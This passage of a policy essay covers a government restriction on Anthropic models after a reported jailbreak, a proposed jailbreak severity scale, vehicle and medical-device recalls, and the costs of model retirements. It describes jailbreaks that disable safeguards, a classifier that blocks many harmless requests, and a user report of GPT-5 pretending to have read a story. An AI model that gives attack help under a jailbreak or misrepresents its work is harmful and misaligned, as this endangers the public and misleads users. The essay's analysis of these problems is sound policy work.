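The government could reply that giving access to a model amounts to releasing it, because rivals can use that access to copy the model by distillation. Anthropic itself has complained that Chinese companies do this. The essay answers that a skilled person can sometimes laboriously reconstruct a program's source code from the version that computers run, yet the regulations explicitly exclude that version from the deemed-export rule. If sharing that version doesn't count as releasing the source code, it is hard to see why giving access to a chatbot should count as releasing the model.

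The essay also rejects the theory about answers, at least for this letter. Lutnick named the two models but did not mention any kind of answer, or any controlled item that answers might help to build. He relied on a regulation about military intelligence in certain countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, but he applied the restriction to citizens of every country and did not identify any military-intelligence use.

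The two analyses differ less than their conclusions suggest, since Rozenshtein also doubted that remote use is an export. The published letter mostly weakens the theory about answers, which was the more promising way to cover ordinary users. The argument about release is strongest for foreigners inside the United States. For users abroad, the government could argue that Anthropic was "sending" the model out of the country, but the weights do not move in that case either.

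### Reasons, review and appeal

On 18 June four members of the House, two from each party, sent Lutnick a letter with twelve questions (Office of Rep. Liccardo, 2026). They requested the technical evaluations behind the order and asked whether other models had the same abilities. They also asked whether Anthropic had received the evidence and a chance to fix the fault, what it would have to do to get the restriction lifted, and who would decide. A company needs most of these answers before it can contest an order or comply with it intelligently.

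Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, answered some questions about the decision at a House hearing in July. According to S&P Global (2026), he said it "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's own evaluation of the risks. He said such assessments happen at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a Commerce Department body that tests AI models. The State, Defense and Energy departments review ordinary licence applications, but he said an "is informed" letter did not need their agreement, and there had been no interagency review.

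Kessler's account may be accurate, but outsiders can't check it without seeing the evaluation. The department that issued the order also judged the evidence and decided when the danger had passed. A government may have to keep the details of a jailbreak secret, because publishing them would help attackers, but it could still show them to the developer and to an independent reviewer with security clearance.

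Anthropic could apply for a licence, but individual licences are poorly suited to a service that it says reaches hundreds of millions of people. It complied with the order and negotiated. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, arguing in part that Fable 5's output is protected informational material. The government lifted the controls a week later, so users regained access through negotiation, before the lawsuit was likely to help them.

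Anthropic supports giving the government the power to block unsafe models, but wants the process to be set out in statute, transparent and "grounded in technical facts". Days before the letter came, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called in an essay for such a power, with third-party assessment and protection against political favouritism.

### What brought the models back

Mythos 5 returned first, although it has fewer safeguards than Fable 5. This makes sense if the concern is who might use the model, because Anthropic knew each Mythos customer by name and the department could approve a list. Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) reports that Lutnick's letter of 26 June removed the licence requirement for the listed organisations, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees. Lutnick kept the right to change the list at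 any time. Fable 5 stayed offline for another five days.

Meanwhile, Anthropic trained a new classifier on the behaviour in Amazon's report. It says the classifier blocks the technique in over 99% of cases, and that the few answers that get through may not be detailed enough to help an attacker. When the classifier blocks a request, the user gets a notice and an answer from the less capable Opus 4.8. The 99% figure applies only to that technique, not to all jailbreaks of Fable 5, and Anthropic thinks no model can be completely resistant to jailbreaks.

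The new classifier also blocks more harmless requests during ordinary coding and debugging. Anthropic had already set Fable 5's classifiers to block many requests that were probably innocent, to leave a "safety margin" around the dangerous ones. A jailbreak that reaches only this margin is unlikely to enable harm, and Anthropic puts Amazon's technique in this category. The new classifier therefore widens a margin that was already cautious. Anthropic did not say how many more harmless requests are now blocked, so nobody outside the company can weigh them against the benefit.

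CAISI tested the old and new safeguards and, according to Anthropic, agreed that both were "extraordinarily strong". This is awkward for the department, because CAISI is part of it and the old safeguards were in place when Lutnick sent his letter. But strong safeguards can still have a particular gap, and CAISI's view is public only in Anthropic's words. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), published by the research organisation FAR.AI on 29 July, provided independent evidence. It estimated how much an attacker would have to spend to reliably get help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks from four leading models. The safeguards of Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol held, while those of Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro could each be defeated for under $300. FAR.AI tested the repaired Fable 5, so its results don't show how good the original safeguards were.

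The government also obtained promises from Anthropic, set out in Lutnick's final letter and listed in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026). The company agreed to look for security risks and deal with them, to work with the government on protocols for these and future models, and to report malicious activity. Lutnick could reimpose the controls if Anthropic broke its commitments or if circumstances changed.

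Anthropic's own list is more specific. Anthropic will give government testers earlier access to models that advance the frontier in areas relevant to national security, and provide staff to help them. It will quickly tell officials about significant jailbreaks and let them test the fixes. It also promised computing power for government research and opened a reporting channel for outside researchers. AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It* considers the channel unusually transparent because anyone can use it without a confidentiality agreement. But the channel pays nothing and covers only cybersecurity, and most other AI companies exclude jailbreaks from such programmes.

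None of these measures checks a user's nationality. Fable 5 came back to the foreigners the order had shut out, which suggests that the government used the restriction mainly as leverage to get a repair and closer cooperation. It got both. Whether the restriction was proportionate depends on whether a lighter measure would have produced the same repair. CNAS sets out a range of responses, from patching the jailbreak, to broader safeguard changes and identity checks, to cutting off public access. The government chose the most severe, a cutoff, but the eventual remedy was close to a patch. Officials would answer that they had asked for a fix on the Friday and that Anthropic had dismissed the problem.

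### A score for jailbreaks

The argument might have been shorter if both sides had agreed on how to measure a jailbreak's severity. Anthropic proposed a scale with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners, and published a draft in early July. The Cyber Jailbreak Severity (CJS) scale runs from CJS-0 (informational) to CJS-4 (critical), and each level is meant to be several times as serious as the one below.

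The score has four parts. *Capability gain* is how far the jailbreak takes an attacker beyond already available tools. *Breadth* is how many kinds of attack it helps with. *Ease of weaponisation* is how little effort and skill somebody needs to turn the technique into an attack, and *discoverability* is how easily an attacker could obtain it. Assessors add the four scores to get a provisional level. They can raise that level if the total understates the danger, for example when there is no quick fix, but they can't lower it. If the capability gain is zero, the scoring stops at CJS-0.

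In a mild hypothetical case, a student rewords a blocked request, and the model points out a flaw in a practice website that any free scanner would find. In a severe one, someone posts a short text on a public forum that gets the model to carry out several unrelated kinds of attack at the level of a leading expert.

| Part of the score | Mild case | Severe case |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Zero, because free tools do the same | Highest, because experts gain abilities they lacked |
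| Breadth | Not scored | High, because it works for unrelated kinds of attack |
| Ease of weaponisation | Not scored | High, because a beginner can paste the text |
| Discoverability | Not scored | Highest, because the text is already public |
| Level | CJS-0 | CJS-4 |

Anthropic's own examples follow the same pattern. *Anthropic widens Fable 5 safeguards & rates jailbreaks* (Mitchell, 2026) describes a public prompt that disables safeguards across many offensive tasks, which is rated CJS-4, and a textbook database flaw, which is rated CJS-0.

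How much a model adds to an attacker's capability depends on the date. Anthropic illustrates this with Log4Shell, a real flaw in widely used software that became public in December 2021. A model that found the flaw just before then would have helped an attacker a great deal, but one that finds it today adds nothing because every scanner detects it. Since the same behaviour can produce different gains, an old score can't simply be reused for a new incident.

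With the scale, both sides in the June dispute would have seen that they disagreed about the size of the capability gain in Amazon's report. The gain was zero, and the jailbreak rates CJS-0, if Anthropic's comparison with weaker models is right, but it was large if Sacks was right about a cyber weapon. The scale would not have settled which was true, but somebody independent could then have tested it. CNAS wants CAISI and the National Security Agency to run such tests routinely, by reproducing each reported jailbreak and trying it on models from other companies. CNAS's proposed criteria also include the length of the task for which a jailbreak works, from a single answer to long automated operations.

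*Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?*, from the security practitioner's newsletter Resilient Cyber, compares the jailbreak scale with CVSS, the standard score for software flaws. Organisations relied on CVSS for years to decide which flaws to fix first, although it doesn't account for whether anyone is exploiting a flaw or what the affected computer does. A jailbreak score could mislead in the same way, because the same technique is far more dangerous in a model that can operate a company's servers than in a customer service chatbot. The newsletter also argues that a scale run by the companies it is used to judge will lack credibility, and favours handing it to an established standards group.

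In November 2026 the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body whose founders include Anthropic and OpenAI, published its own Jailbreak Rating Framework. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks across capability gains* finds it strikingly similar to Anthropic's draft. The forum's framework rates much the same four things from zero to three and gives the most weight to capability gain, which it also measures against existing tools. The idea has spread from one company to the industry but is not yet a standard. The forum is taking comments on version 1.0 until 21 December and advises against relying on it before then.

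### The request to OpenAI

In late June, while Fable 5 was still offline, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 only to a small group of approved customers at the US government's request. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, wrote that this was not "quite the process that we think is optimal".

OpenAI had received a request, not an order. An executive order from earlier that month had set up a voluntary arrangement for developers to show the government their most capable models up to 30 days before giving them to trusted partners. But companies had just seen the government force a model offline. One person familiar with the events told Axios that the letter to Anthropic had created "a de-facto licensing regime". At the July hearing, a congressman asked whether the government could make the next developer come forward. Kessler replied that companies now knew BIS had "tools at our disposal" to limit a model's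 distribution if they did not follow the voluntary route.

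## What do recalls of cars, medical devices and public-sector systems show?

In the dispute over Fable 5, there was no established procedure for deciding whether the model was defective or for checking the repair. US regulators of cars and medical devices have had such procedures for decades and now apply them to products that contain AI. Governments have also cancelled dozens of their own automated systems, but cancelling a system doesn't undo the decisions officials have already made with it.

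### How a US car recall works

A car recall starts with a safety defect, which US law treats as a fault that creates an unreasonable risk of crashes, injury or death. A manufacturer that finds one has five working days to report it to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). The report, which NHTSA publishes, must describe the fault, the vehicles affected, the events that led to the manufacturer's decision and the remedy. The manufacturer must also notify dealers and owners in writing, repair the cars for free, and tell NHTSA every quarter how many it has repaired. Owners can use a car's identification number to check whether it still needs the repair.

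NHTSA can investigate without waiting for the manufacturer, and it publishes a list of its investigations. Anyone can file a *defect petition* asking for one. A *preliminary evaluation* examines how far a suspected problem extends, and an *engineering analysis* studies it in more depth. A *recall query* checks whether an earlier recall covered enough vehicles and whether the remedy worked. NHTSA can order a recall, but manufacturers usually agree to one first.

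A software update sent over the air can still be a recall, because the legal duty depends on the risk, not on where the repair takes place. This confuses people. After the robotaxi company Waymo issued one recall, the television station ABC11 reported that almost 4,000 cars were coming off the road. It later corrected the story, *Waymo recalls thousands of robotaxis due to software glitch* (2026), because the cars had stayed in service.

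Sometimes a company finishes the repair months before it files the recall. After Waymo's cars hit gates and chains across roads, the company installed improved software on its whole fleet by 26 December 2024. It filed the recall the following May to meet "regulatory reporting obligations", according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E-034* (2025). The filing put the defect and the remedy on public record, so NHTSA can check later incidents against them.

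Not every safety update leads to a recall. In April 2026 NHTSA closed an investigation into a Tesla feature that lets owners move a parked car with their phones. The cars had hit garage doors, gates and other parked cars, mostly at low speed and without reported injuries. Tesla had sent out several updates, and NHTSA decided it did not need to do more, but said that closing the case did not mean there was no defect, according to CNA's *US regulator ends probe into Tesla's 'actually smart summon' feature*.

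### Cruise, Tesla and Waymo

The table compares eight recalls of automated driving software. Tesla had to reach cars that its customers own, whereas Waymo owns its whole fleet and can change every car itself, much as a provider can change a hosted model.

| Recall | Defect | Vehicles | Remedy | What happened next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cruise, November 2023 | Could drive on after hitting a person | 950 | Software update | Cruise never resumed driverless service |
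| Tesla Autopilot, December 2023 | Controls too weak to prevent misuse by drivers | 2,031,220 | Stronger alerts and checks, sent over the air | NHTSA opened a recall query four months later |
| Waymo, May 2025 | Collisions with gates and chains | 1,212 | Software update | Waymo reported that such collisions had become much less likely |
| Waymo, December 2025 | Passing stopped school buses | 3,067 | Software update | NHTSA opened a recall query in November 2026 |
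| Waymo, May 2026 | Driving into floodwater on faster roads | 3,791 | Limits on where and when the cars drive, while Waymo developed a final fix | Waymo paused service in two states that month |
| Waymo, June 2026 | Entering freeway construction zones | 3,871 | Software update and operational changes | Similar incidents in October and November |
| Waymo, November 2026 | Entering closed freeway lanes | 4,488 | No freeway driving, while Waymo works on a fix | California wants proof before the cars return |
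| Waymo, November 2026 | Not staying stopped for police hand signals | 4,488 | Software update | Too recent to judge |

Cruise, a robotaxi company owned by General Motors, issued its recall after a crash in San Francisco on 2 October 2023. A car with a human driver hit a woman and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi, which hit her and stopped. The software then misjudged the type of collision and tried to pull over, dragging her about six metres. California suspended Cruise's driverless permits three weeks later, and the company soon stopped driverless operations everywhere.

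Cruise had also failed to tell regulators fully about the dragging, and it later paid penalties for that failure. Its update was meant to keep the car still after a similar crash. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024, before any driverless service had resumed, so the update was never properly tested on the road.

Tesla's recall dealt with a different kind of fault. Autopilot steers and controls speed, but the driver has to stay attentive. Tesla accepted, in words NHTSA later quoted, that the system's controls "may be insufficient to prevent driver misuse". According to the company's description, reproduced by the Tesla news site Teslarati, the remedy included more prominent visual alerts, extra checks when a driver turned on automatic steering, and eventual suspension of the feature for drivers who repeatedly failed to pay attention.

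By the end of 2025 Tesla had updated 2,007,492 of the cars, or 98.8%, according to NHTSA's *Recall Quarterly Report 23V838* (2026). Even with over-the-air updates, reaching the last cars took a long time. About 14,000 received the update during 2025, and almost 24,000 still lacked it at the end of the year.

That figure counts a car as repaired once the update is installed, even if its driver still isn't watching the road. NHTSA opened its recall query in April 2024, on the same day it published *Additional Information Regarding EA22002* (2024), its account of the investigation that led to the recall. The agency was concerned about crashes in cars that already had the update. Owners also had to opt in to part of the remedy, and could easily reverse it.

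### A fix on every car that did not end the problem

Waymo's school bus recall is the clearest example of a remedy that reached every vehicle but still left a problem. US drivers must stop for a school bus when its red lights are flashing or its stop arm is extended, because children may be crossing. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025) traces the fault to a software release of 20 August 2025, which changed how the cars predicted what other road users would do. After the release, a robotaxi that had stopped for a bus could wrongly determine that it was blocking the bus and drive on to get out of the way.

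The first known case of a Waymo car driving around a stopped school bus was on 22 September. NHTSA began a preliminary evaluation on 17 October in response to media reports (*Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus*, 2025). Waymo's engineers identified the cause that month, and the company installed a fix on all the affected cars between 5 and 17 November. It decided on a recall on 2 December. NHTSA's formal request for information, *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), is dated the next day. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations and no collisions.

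In January 2026 robotaxis again passed school buses in Austin, Texas, and the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents, opened its own inquiry. On 6 November NHTSA opened a recall query because most of the incidents it had identified happened after Waymo said the fix was complete. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to The Straits Times' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo replied that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

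The later incidents show that installing the fix on the whole fleet did not end the behaviour, but they don't prove that the update did nothing. The faulty release was on the road for about two months before the fix, and nearly a year has passed since, so most of the incidents could have come after the fix even if they had become rarer. The later incidents may also have a different cause, which NHTSA is trying to establish. Waymo's record since March is encouraging, but citations can miss violations because each one requires someone to report the car and an officer to act.

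A similar sequence began in April and May 2026, when 13 Waymo cars drove into freeway construction zones in Phoenix and the San Francisco Bay Area. The company stopped freeway driving, began updating the software on 16 June, started returning cars to freeways on 25 June and finished the updates on 29 June, according to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E035* (2026). The new software was better at recognising construction zones and gave them priority over other freeway hazards.

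Rivers (2026) reports in *Waymo Issues Two Important Safety Recalls On The Same Day* that eight more incidents occurred in closed lanes between 1 October and 6 November, and three on 9 November. One car briefly drove onto the shoulder to overtake police who were slowing traffic. Nobody was hurt in these incidents.

California acted faster than the federal regulator. Its Department of Motor Vehicles, which licenses driverless cars, barred Waymo from the state's freeways on 11 November, two days after the latest incidents. CBS News' *California DMV blocks Waymo robotaxis from freeways after construction zone incidents* reports that the ban will stay until Waymo shows that its fixes work. Waymo then halted freeway service nationwide and filed a new recall on 19 November, according to The Straits Times' *Waymo recalls self-driving cars over closed freeway lanes, manual traffic control*. In a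 recall, the manufacturer normally declares its own remedy complete, and the regulator investigates if problems continue. California's permit instead requires the company to provide evidence that the remedy works before it can resume service.

The freeway ban and the flood recall both restrict the cars' driving while engineers look for a permanent repair. According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026), Waymo changed its maps and added weather limits on the day an empty car drove into floodwater. NHTSA accepted this as an interim remedy but told the company to describe the final one in an amended report. Waymo's cars still entered flooded streets after these changes, and the company paused service in Georgia and Texas in May as a result.

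### Corrections and removals of medical devices

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) divides medical device recalls into corrections and removals. In a *correction*, the manufacturer repairs, adjusts, relabels or inspects the device where it is. In a *removal*, the device goes somewhere else for repair or disposal. A hospital that receives a recall notice about its scanner could therefore keep using it after a software update. A manufacturer generally has ten working days to report a correction or removal made to reduce a health risk.

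The FDA also assigns each recall to a class, according to how dangerous the fault is:

- *Class I:* there is a reasonable probability that using the device will cause death or serious harm.
- *Class II:* the device may cause temporary or reversible harm, or serious harm is only a remote possibility.
- *Class III:* the device is unlikely to harm anyone's health.

The class of a medical device recall and its remedy are separate decisions. A manufacturer may physically remove a device for a Class III fault, the least serious kind, even though a Class I fault, the most serious, may need only new software.

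*Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Lee, Kramer and colleagues, 2025) matched 950 devices from the FDA's list of devices that use AI to the agency's recall database in November 2024. Sixty of them, or 6.3%, had been involved in 182 recalls. The study counted a recall that covered three devices as three events.

| Cause given by the manufacturer | Recalls |
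|---|---|
| Wrong diagnosis or measurement | 109 |
| Delay or loss of function | 44 |
| Physical hazard | 14 |
| Biochemical hazard | 13 |

About 43% of the recalls came within a year of the FDA clearing the device, roughly double the rate for all devices cleared by the same route, called 510(k). That route usually requires a manufacturer to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market, but it doesn't require a trial on patients. When the study ended, 108 of the recalls were unresolved, 20 of them after more than three years.

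The researchers then looked for published evidence that each device had been tested on clinical data. Devices without such evidence had 2.8 times the odds of a recall (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for factors such as manufacturer type and medical specialty. If 3% of devices with such evidence were recalled, that ratio would imply a recall rate of about 8% for those without it. Devices from publicly traded companies had 5.9 times the odds of a recall, which could reflect pressure to launch quickly. These companies may also sell more units, which would give them more chances to discover a fault.

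A second study makes the link between testing and recalls look less certain. *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 devices, of which 43 had been recalled, after a median of 458 days. In the raw figures, as in the earlier study, devices without a clinical performance study were recalled more often (7.8%) than those with one (2.6%). But after adjustment, devices for which information about such a study was missing had only 1.39 times the rate of recall, with a plausible range of 0.84 to 3.52, which includes no difference.

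Ren and colleagues also found that 12.1% of products combining software with hardware had been recalled, compared with 2.1% of standalone software. Some recalls of AI devices may therefore have had little to do with the AI. The most commonly reported type of problem for recalled products was how people used the device, similar to Tesla's trouble with inattentive drivers.

Neither study can count the faults that manufacturers fixed without a recall, and Lee and colleagues left out updates that were not labelled as recalls. The US health department told Healthcare Brew (2025) that it could not confirm Lee and colleagues' figures, but it did not offer others. A low recall rate may mean that a device is safe, or that nobody has noticed or reported its faults.

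### Approving a change before making it

A manufacturer normally needs new FDA clearance for a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. This rule works for devices that change every few years, but it could delay improvements to a model that its maker wants to retrain every few months. Congress therefore gave the FDA explicit power in 2022 to approve a *predetermined change control plan* along with the device. The manufacturer can then make the changes described in the plan without applying again.

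The plan has three parts. A *description of modifications* lists what may change. A *modification protocol* sets out how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain and test the model, and install the new version. An *impact assessment* weighs the benefits and risks of the changes, including how the changes affect one another.

Suppose a company sells software that detects collapsed lungs in chest X-rays. Its plan might allow retraining on images from new scanner brands, provided the new version still finds at least 95% of collapsed lungs in a fixed test set and raises no more false alarms than before. If a version finds only 93%, the company can't release it under the plan. If the plan covers only adults, the company needs a new application to use the software on children.

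TechTarget's *Public companies linked to 92% of AI medical device recalls* notes that the FDA completed guidance on simpler approval of AI devices at the end of 2024. The guidance is not binding. A plan doesn't remove the duty to report a dangerous fault, and it can't protect against a fault that the agreed tests don't measure. Waymo's school bus problem began with an ordinary software release, as did the flattery in OpenAI's GPT-4o. A plan for either would have helped only if it had included a test for that behaviour.

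### Why governments cancelled their own systems

Public authorities use automated systems to detect welfare fraud, assess children's risk of abuse, predict crime and sort visa applications. *Automating Public Services* (Redden, Brand and colleagues, 2022) identified 61 automated systems that authorities in Europe, North America, Australia and New Zealand had paused or cancelled. No official register of cancellations existed, so the researchers searched news coverage, official documents and earlier research, and added interviews and freedom of information requests.

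The most common reasons agencies stopped using a system included their own doubts about whether it worked, legal challenges, public protest and investigations by journalists. Concerns about discrimination and privacy also contributed, and several pressures often combined. Some agencies stopped only after outsiders had spent years collecting evidence.

The study can't measure what share of government systems fail, because nobody knows how many exist. Its method is also more likely to find cases that caused a public argument than those an agency dropped quietly. The findings suggest that without a duty to report defects, finding a fault depends heavily on whether the people affected can get help from a lawyer, campaign group or reporter.

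### Remaking the decisions

Britain's 2020 exam grades show why cancelling a system may not be enough. The pandemic had closed schools, so pupils could not sit their A-levels, the exams that decide most university places. In England, the exams regulator, Ofqual, asked teachers to grade each pupil and rank the pupils in each subject. It worried that teachers would be generous, so it adjusted the grades with an algorithm. This was a statistical formula, not a learned model like the one behind ChatGPT, but it raised the same question about remedies.

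For larger classes, the algorithm worked roughly as follows:

1. It took the school's results in the subject over recent years.
2. It adjusted them for differences between this year's pupils and earlier ones in their previous exam results.
3. It used the result to set how many pupils at the school would get each grade.
4. It handed out those grades in the order of the teachers' ranking.

An excellent pupil was therefore unlikely to get the top grade if nobody at their school had recently earned it. Pupils in very small classes kept their teachers' grades because there was too little past data, and this tended to help private schools.

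Ofqual published the results on 13 August, and about 39% of the grades were lower than the teachers had proposed. After four days of protest, the government and Ofqual abandoned the algorithm and gave each pupil the teacher's grade or the calculated one, whichever was higher. If they had only promised not to use the algorithm again, the pupils would have kept their lowered grades.

By then universities had turned some applicants away and given the places to others. The government removed its limit on student numbers so that universities could admit more people, but some courses were full and some students had to wait a year. The remedy therefore had to cover decisions that other institutions had based on the faulty grades.

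This case was unusually easy because Ofqual knew every pupil affected and still had the teachers' grades to fall back on. But the replacement grades weren't clearly more accurate. The share of A-level entries in England with one of the top two grades rose from about 25% in 2019 to 38%, a jump that is hard to explain by pupils suddenly improving. Ofqual chose a remedy that was fast and left no pupil worse off, but made results harder to compare with other years.

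### What carries over to general-purpose models

A general-purpose model has no single use, and this makes some parts of a recall system harder to copy than others.

| Feature | Cars and medical devices | Hosted model | Downloaded weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identified units | Serial numbers, and usually known owners | Version numbers and customer accounts | A hash identifies an exact copy but not who has it |
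| Defect standard | Risk of injury in a known use | Workable for specific faults | The same, but the holder may change both the model and its use |
| Public register | The regulator runs one | Possible | Possible, and holders could look up their version |
| Completion check | Repaired units divided by affected units | The provider can change every copy it runs | Nobody knows the total |
| Check that the remedy works | Later incidents and reopened inquiries | Repeated tests and incident reports | Tests of the new version, but little information about private use |

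A public register would be the easiest to adopt. It could list the affected versions, the fault, the remedy and the date, much like NHTSA's reports. Developers already publish some of this voluntarily, as OpenAI did after the GPT-4o rollback, while the incident reports required by the EU's AI Act go to authorities. A register would also help businesses that build on a model find out whether a fault affects their product. Each version would need a permanent identifier, because a provider can change a hosted model without changing its name.

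The hardest part is defining a defect. A car that passes a stopped school bus has broken a traffic law whatever its passengers wanted, but the same chatbot answer can help one person repair a computer network and another attack it. Regulators could still define narrower defects, such as revealing a patient's record or exceeding a stated limit on dangerous help. Providers could also commit in advance to particular uses, as medical device makers do, but many people use general-purpose models because they aren't restricted to particular uses.

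The main lesson from Waymo's recalls is to keep looking for the fault after the update. Outsiders could see robotaxis pass school buses, and Austin's school district had documented 19 violations. Chatbot conversations, by contrast, are mostly private, so unless a regulator gave independent investigators access to them, it would have to depend more on tests, user complaints and the provider's own records.

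A model's provider usually can't repair past decisions made using the model. If a council used a faulty chatbot to summarise benefit claims, the provider could correct the model but wouldn't know which families had lost money. Only the council could reopen their cases, and it would need the original documents and a record of which model version it used for each claim.

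## What does a withdrawal cost the people who relied on the model?

A council that wants to check old decisions may need the model that helped make them, but the provider may have switched it off by then. Developers retire hosted models far more often than they withdraw them over a fault, so most evidence about what users lose comes from retirements, which at least usually come with notice.

### How dependence arises

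Businesses build software around how a particular model behaves. Suppose an insurer uses a model to score claims from 0 to 100 for signs of fraud, and sends those above 70 to an investigator. If that model is withdrawn, its replacement may be better at spotting fraud but give lower scores overall. With the threshold still at 70, fewer claims would reach the investigator. The insurer would have to test the new model on old claims and choose a new threshold.

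Some customers can't use the replacement at all. The developer of a family wellness app wrote on Google's developer forum that the app's data must stay in Canada, but the newer Gemini models seemed to run only on a global, US or EU service (*Gemini 2.5 Flash migration path preserving Canadian data residency in northamerica-northeast1*). Customers who have fine-tuned an OpenAI model also lose that work, because OpenAI shuts down fine-tuned versions along with the model they came from.

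Researchers who want to repeat or extend a study depend on the model it used. Other people treat a chatbot as a friend and grow attached to its manner, which a more capable model doesn't replace.

### Dated versions and moving names

Customers can protect themselves for a while by *pinning* a version. They request a dated snapshot, such as gpt-4o-2024-11-20, which the provider promises not to change. This avoids surprises, but they keep the version's known faults until they switch. The alternative is a *moving alias*, a name that the provider points at the newest version. In May 2026, for example, Google switched the alias gemini-flash-latest to Gemini 3.5 Flash. Customers who use an alias get every correction immediately, along with any new faults.

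Pinning only postpones the change. After a model retires, requests for it normally produce an error, which breaks the application but at least alerts its owner. Google now often sends the requests to a newer model instead, which keeps the application running, but on a model its owner may never have tested. It did this with Gemini 3.7 Flash on 8 October 2026, eight weeks after releasing it. Releasebot's *Gemini API Updates & Release Notes*, a copy of Google's announcements, shows that requests for Gemini 4 Argon will also be rerouted on 15 December, two months after its release. Google warns that the replacement may do more reasoning on hard tasks, which makes answers slower and more expensive.

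A tested fallback model is the best protection against a sudden withdrawal. When Anthropic disabled Fable 5 within hours, its older models kept running, so customers who had already tested one could switch to it.

### How much notice the companies give

The table compares the policies for business customers in OpenAI's documentation, Anthropic's *Model deprecations* and Google's *Gemini deprecations*.

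| | OpenAI | Anthropic | Google |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minimum notice | Six months for generally available models; three for specialised variants and image models; as little as two weeks for previews | 60 days for publicly released models | No fixed period; Google lists the earliest possible date and promises "advance notice" of the exact one |
| Stated exception | "Safety or compliance concerns" | None | None |
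| After the date | Requests fail, though some customers can arrange dedicated capacity | Requests fail | Requests fail or go to a newer model |
| Recent example | GPT-4o, three months | Claude Opus 4.5, 60 days | Gemini 2.5 Pro, 29 days until rerouting |

OpenAI's exception presumably covers legal orders. Anthropic has no written exception, but the loss of Fable 5 showed that a government order can override its 60-day notice period.

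OpenAI also seems to have broken its own rule. On 14 October 2026 it announced that the dated versions of GPT-4o, GPT-4o mini and GPT-4.1 would shut down on 14 January 2027. Three months is half the notice it promises for generally available models, and it gave no safety reason. Google told customers on 18 September that the Gemini 2.5 models were "not deprecated" and would continue until further notice, but it deprecated two of the three main ones about six weeks later, on 2 November.

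Companies that resell access set their own retirement dates. GitHub (2026) announced in July that it would drop Claude Opus 4.5 from its Copilot programming tool on 1 September, almost five months before Anthropic's retirement date. It dropped Opus 4.6 on the same day, although Anthropic still lists that model as active. At Google Cloud, new customers lose access to a stable model a month before it retires (*Model versions*), so a business moving an old application to a new account may have less time than it expects.

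### The two removals of GPT-4o

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model for 451 days (Wu, 2026, *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*). OpenAI replaced it with GPT-5 on 7 August 2025, and most users immediately lost access to GPT-4o. During the GPT-5 launch demonstration, OpenAI had GPT-4o write its own eulogy. Users protested under the hashtag #Keep4o, and within days OpenAI restored the model as an option for paying customers.

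Users did not get the model back entirely as before, because from September OpenAI's system could move a sensitive or emotional conversation to another model, regardless of which one they had chosen.

On 29 January 2026, OpenAI (2026) gave about two weeks' notice that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT for the final time, on 13 February. It said it had restored the model earlier because some subscribers needed time to move their work and preferred its warmth. It added that newer models now offered more control over tone and that only 0.1% of users still chose GPT-4o each day. That figure makes the loss look smaller than it was, because most users were on the free plan and could not choose GPT-4o, and because even 0.1% of 100 million users would be 100,000 people.

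| Route | End of access |
|---|---|
| ChatGPT | 13 February 2026 |
| API, the version used in ChatGPT | 17 February 2026 |
| Custom GPTs (tailored chatbots) of business and education customers | 3 April 2026 |
| API, dated versions | 14 January 2027 |

Users kept their old conversations, but according to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, newer models would continue them. OpenAI later gave longer notice for some ChatGPT models. Its *Model release notes* list a sunset period of 90 days for o3 and 30 days for GPT-4.5.

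### What the protesters objected to

In *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human*, Lai (2026) studied the first protest through 1,482 English posts on X that used the hashtag. The posts came from 381 accounts between 6 and 14 August 2025, and two researchers read and coded all of them. About 27% of the posts expressed attachment to the model and 13% described depending on it for work; 6.3% did both. One person wrote that losing GPT-4o without warning was "a huge blow to business", and another regretted not having had a chance to say goodbye.

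Lai also tested whether the loss of choice turned private complaints into a campaign about rights. Of the posts that mentioned losing a choice, 27.7% also used the language of rights or consent, compared with 14.9% of the others. Among 31 posts with words such as "forced", 51.6% did. These are associations in a small sample, and complaining about losing a choice is already close to talking about rights. Grief was not noticeably more common in posts that mentioned choice, which suggests that a gentler transition would have answered some of the objections but not all.

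Wu collected 61,846 original posts from August 2025 to March 2026 and had GPT-4o mini classify them. Users' reasons for keeping GPT-4o included relationships built up over time, doubts about its replacements and objections to how OpenAI had made the decision. Both studies cover only people who used the campaign's hashtag, so neither can show what share of ChatGPT's users minded the withdrawal.

Complaints about quality also appeared outside the campaign. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, includes one from a writer who had found GPT-4o's criticism of fiction sharp. The writer complained that GPT-5 pretended to have read a story when it clearly hadn't.

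*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical comparison of GPT models, suggests seeing the protest as grief over a broken attachment rather than a rational judgement about lost abilities. That interpretation fits many of the posts, but it doesn't fit the people whose work had depended on the model.

### Attachment is not evidence of harm

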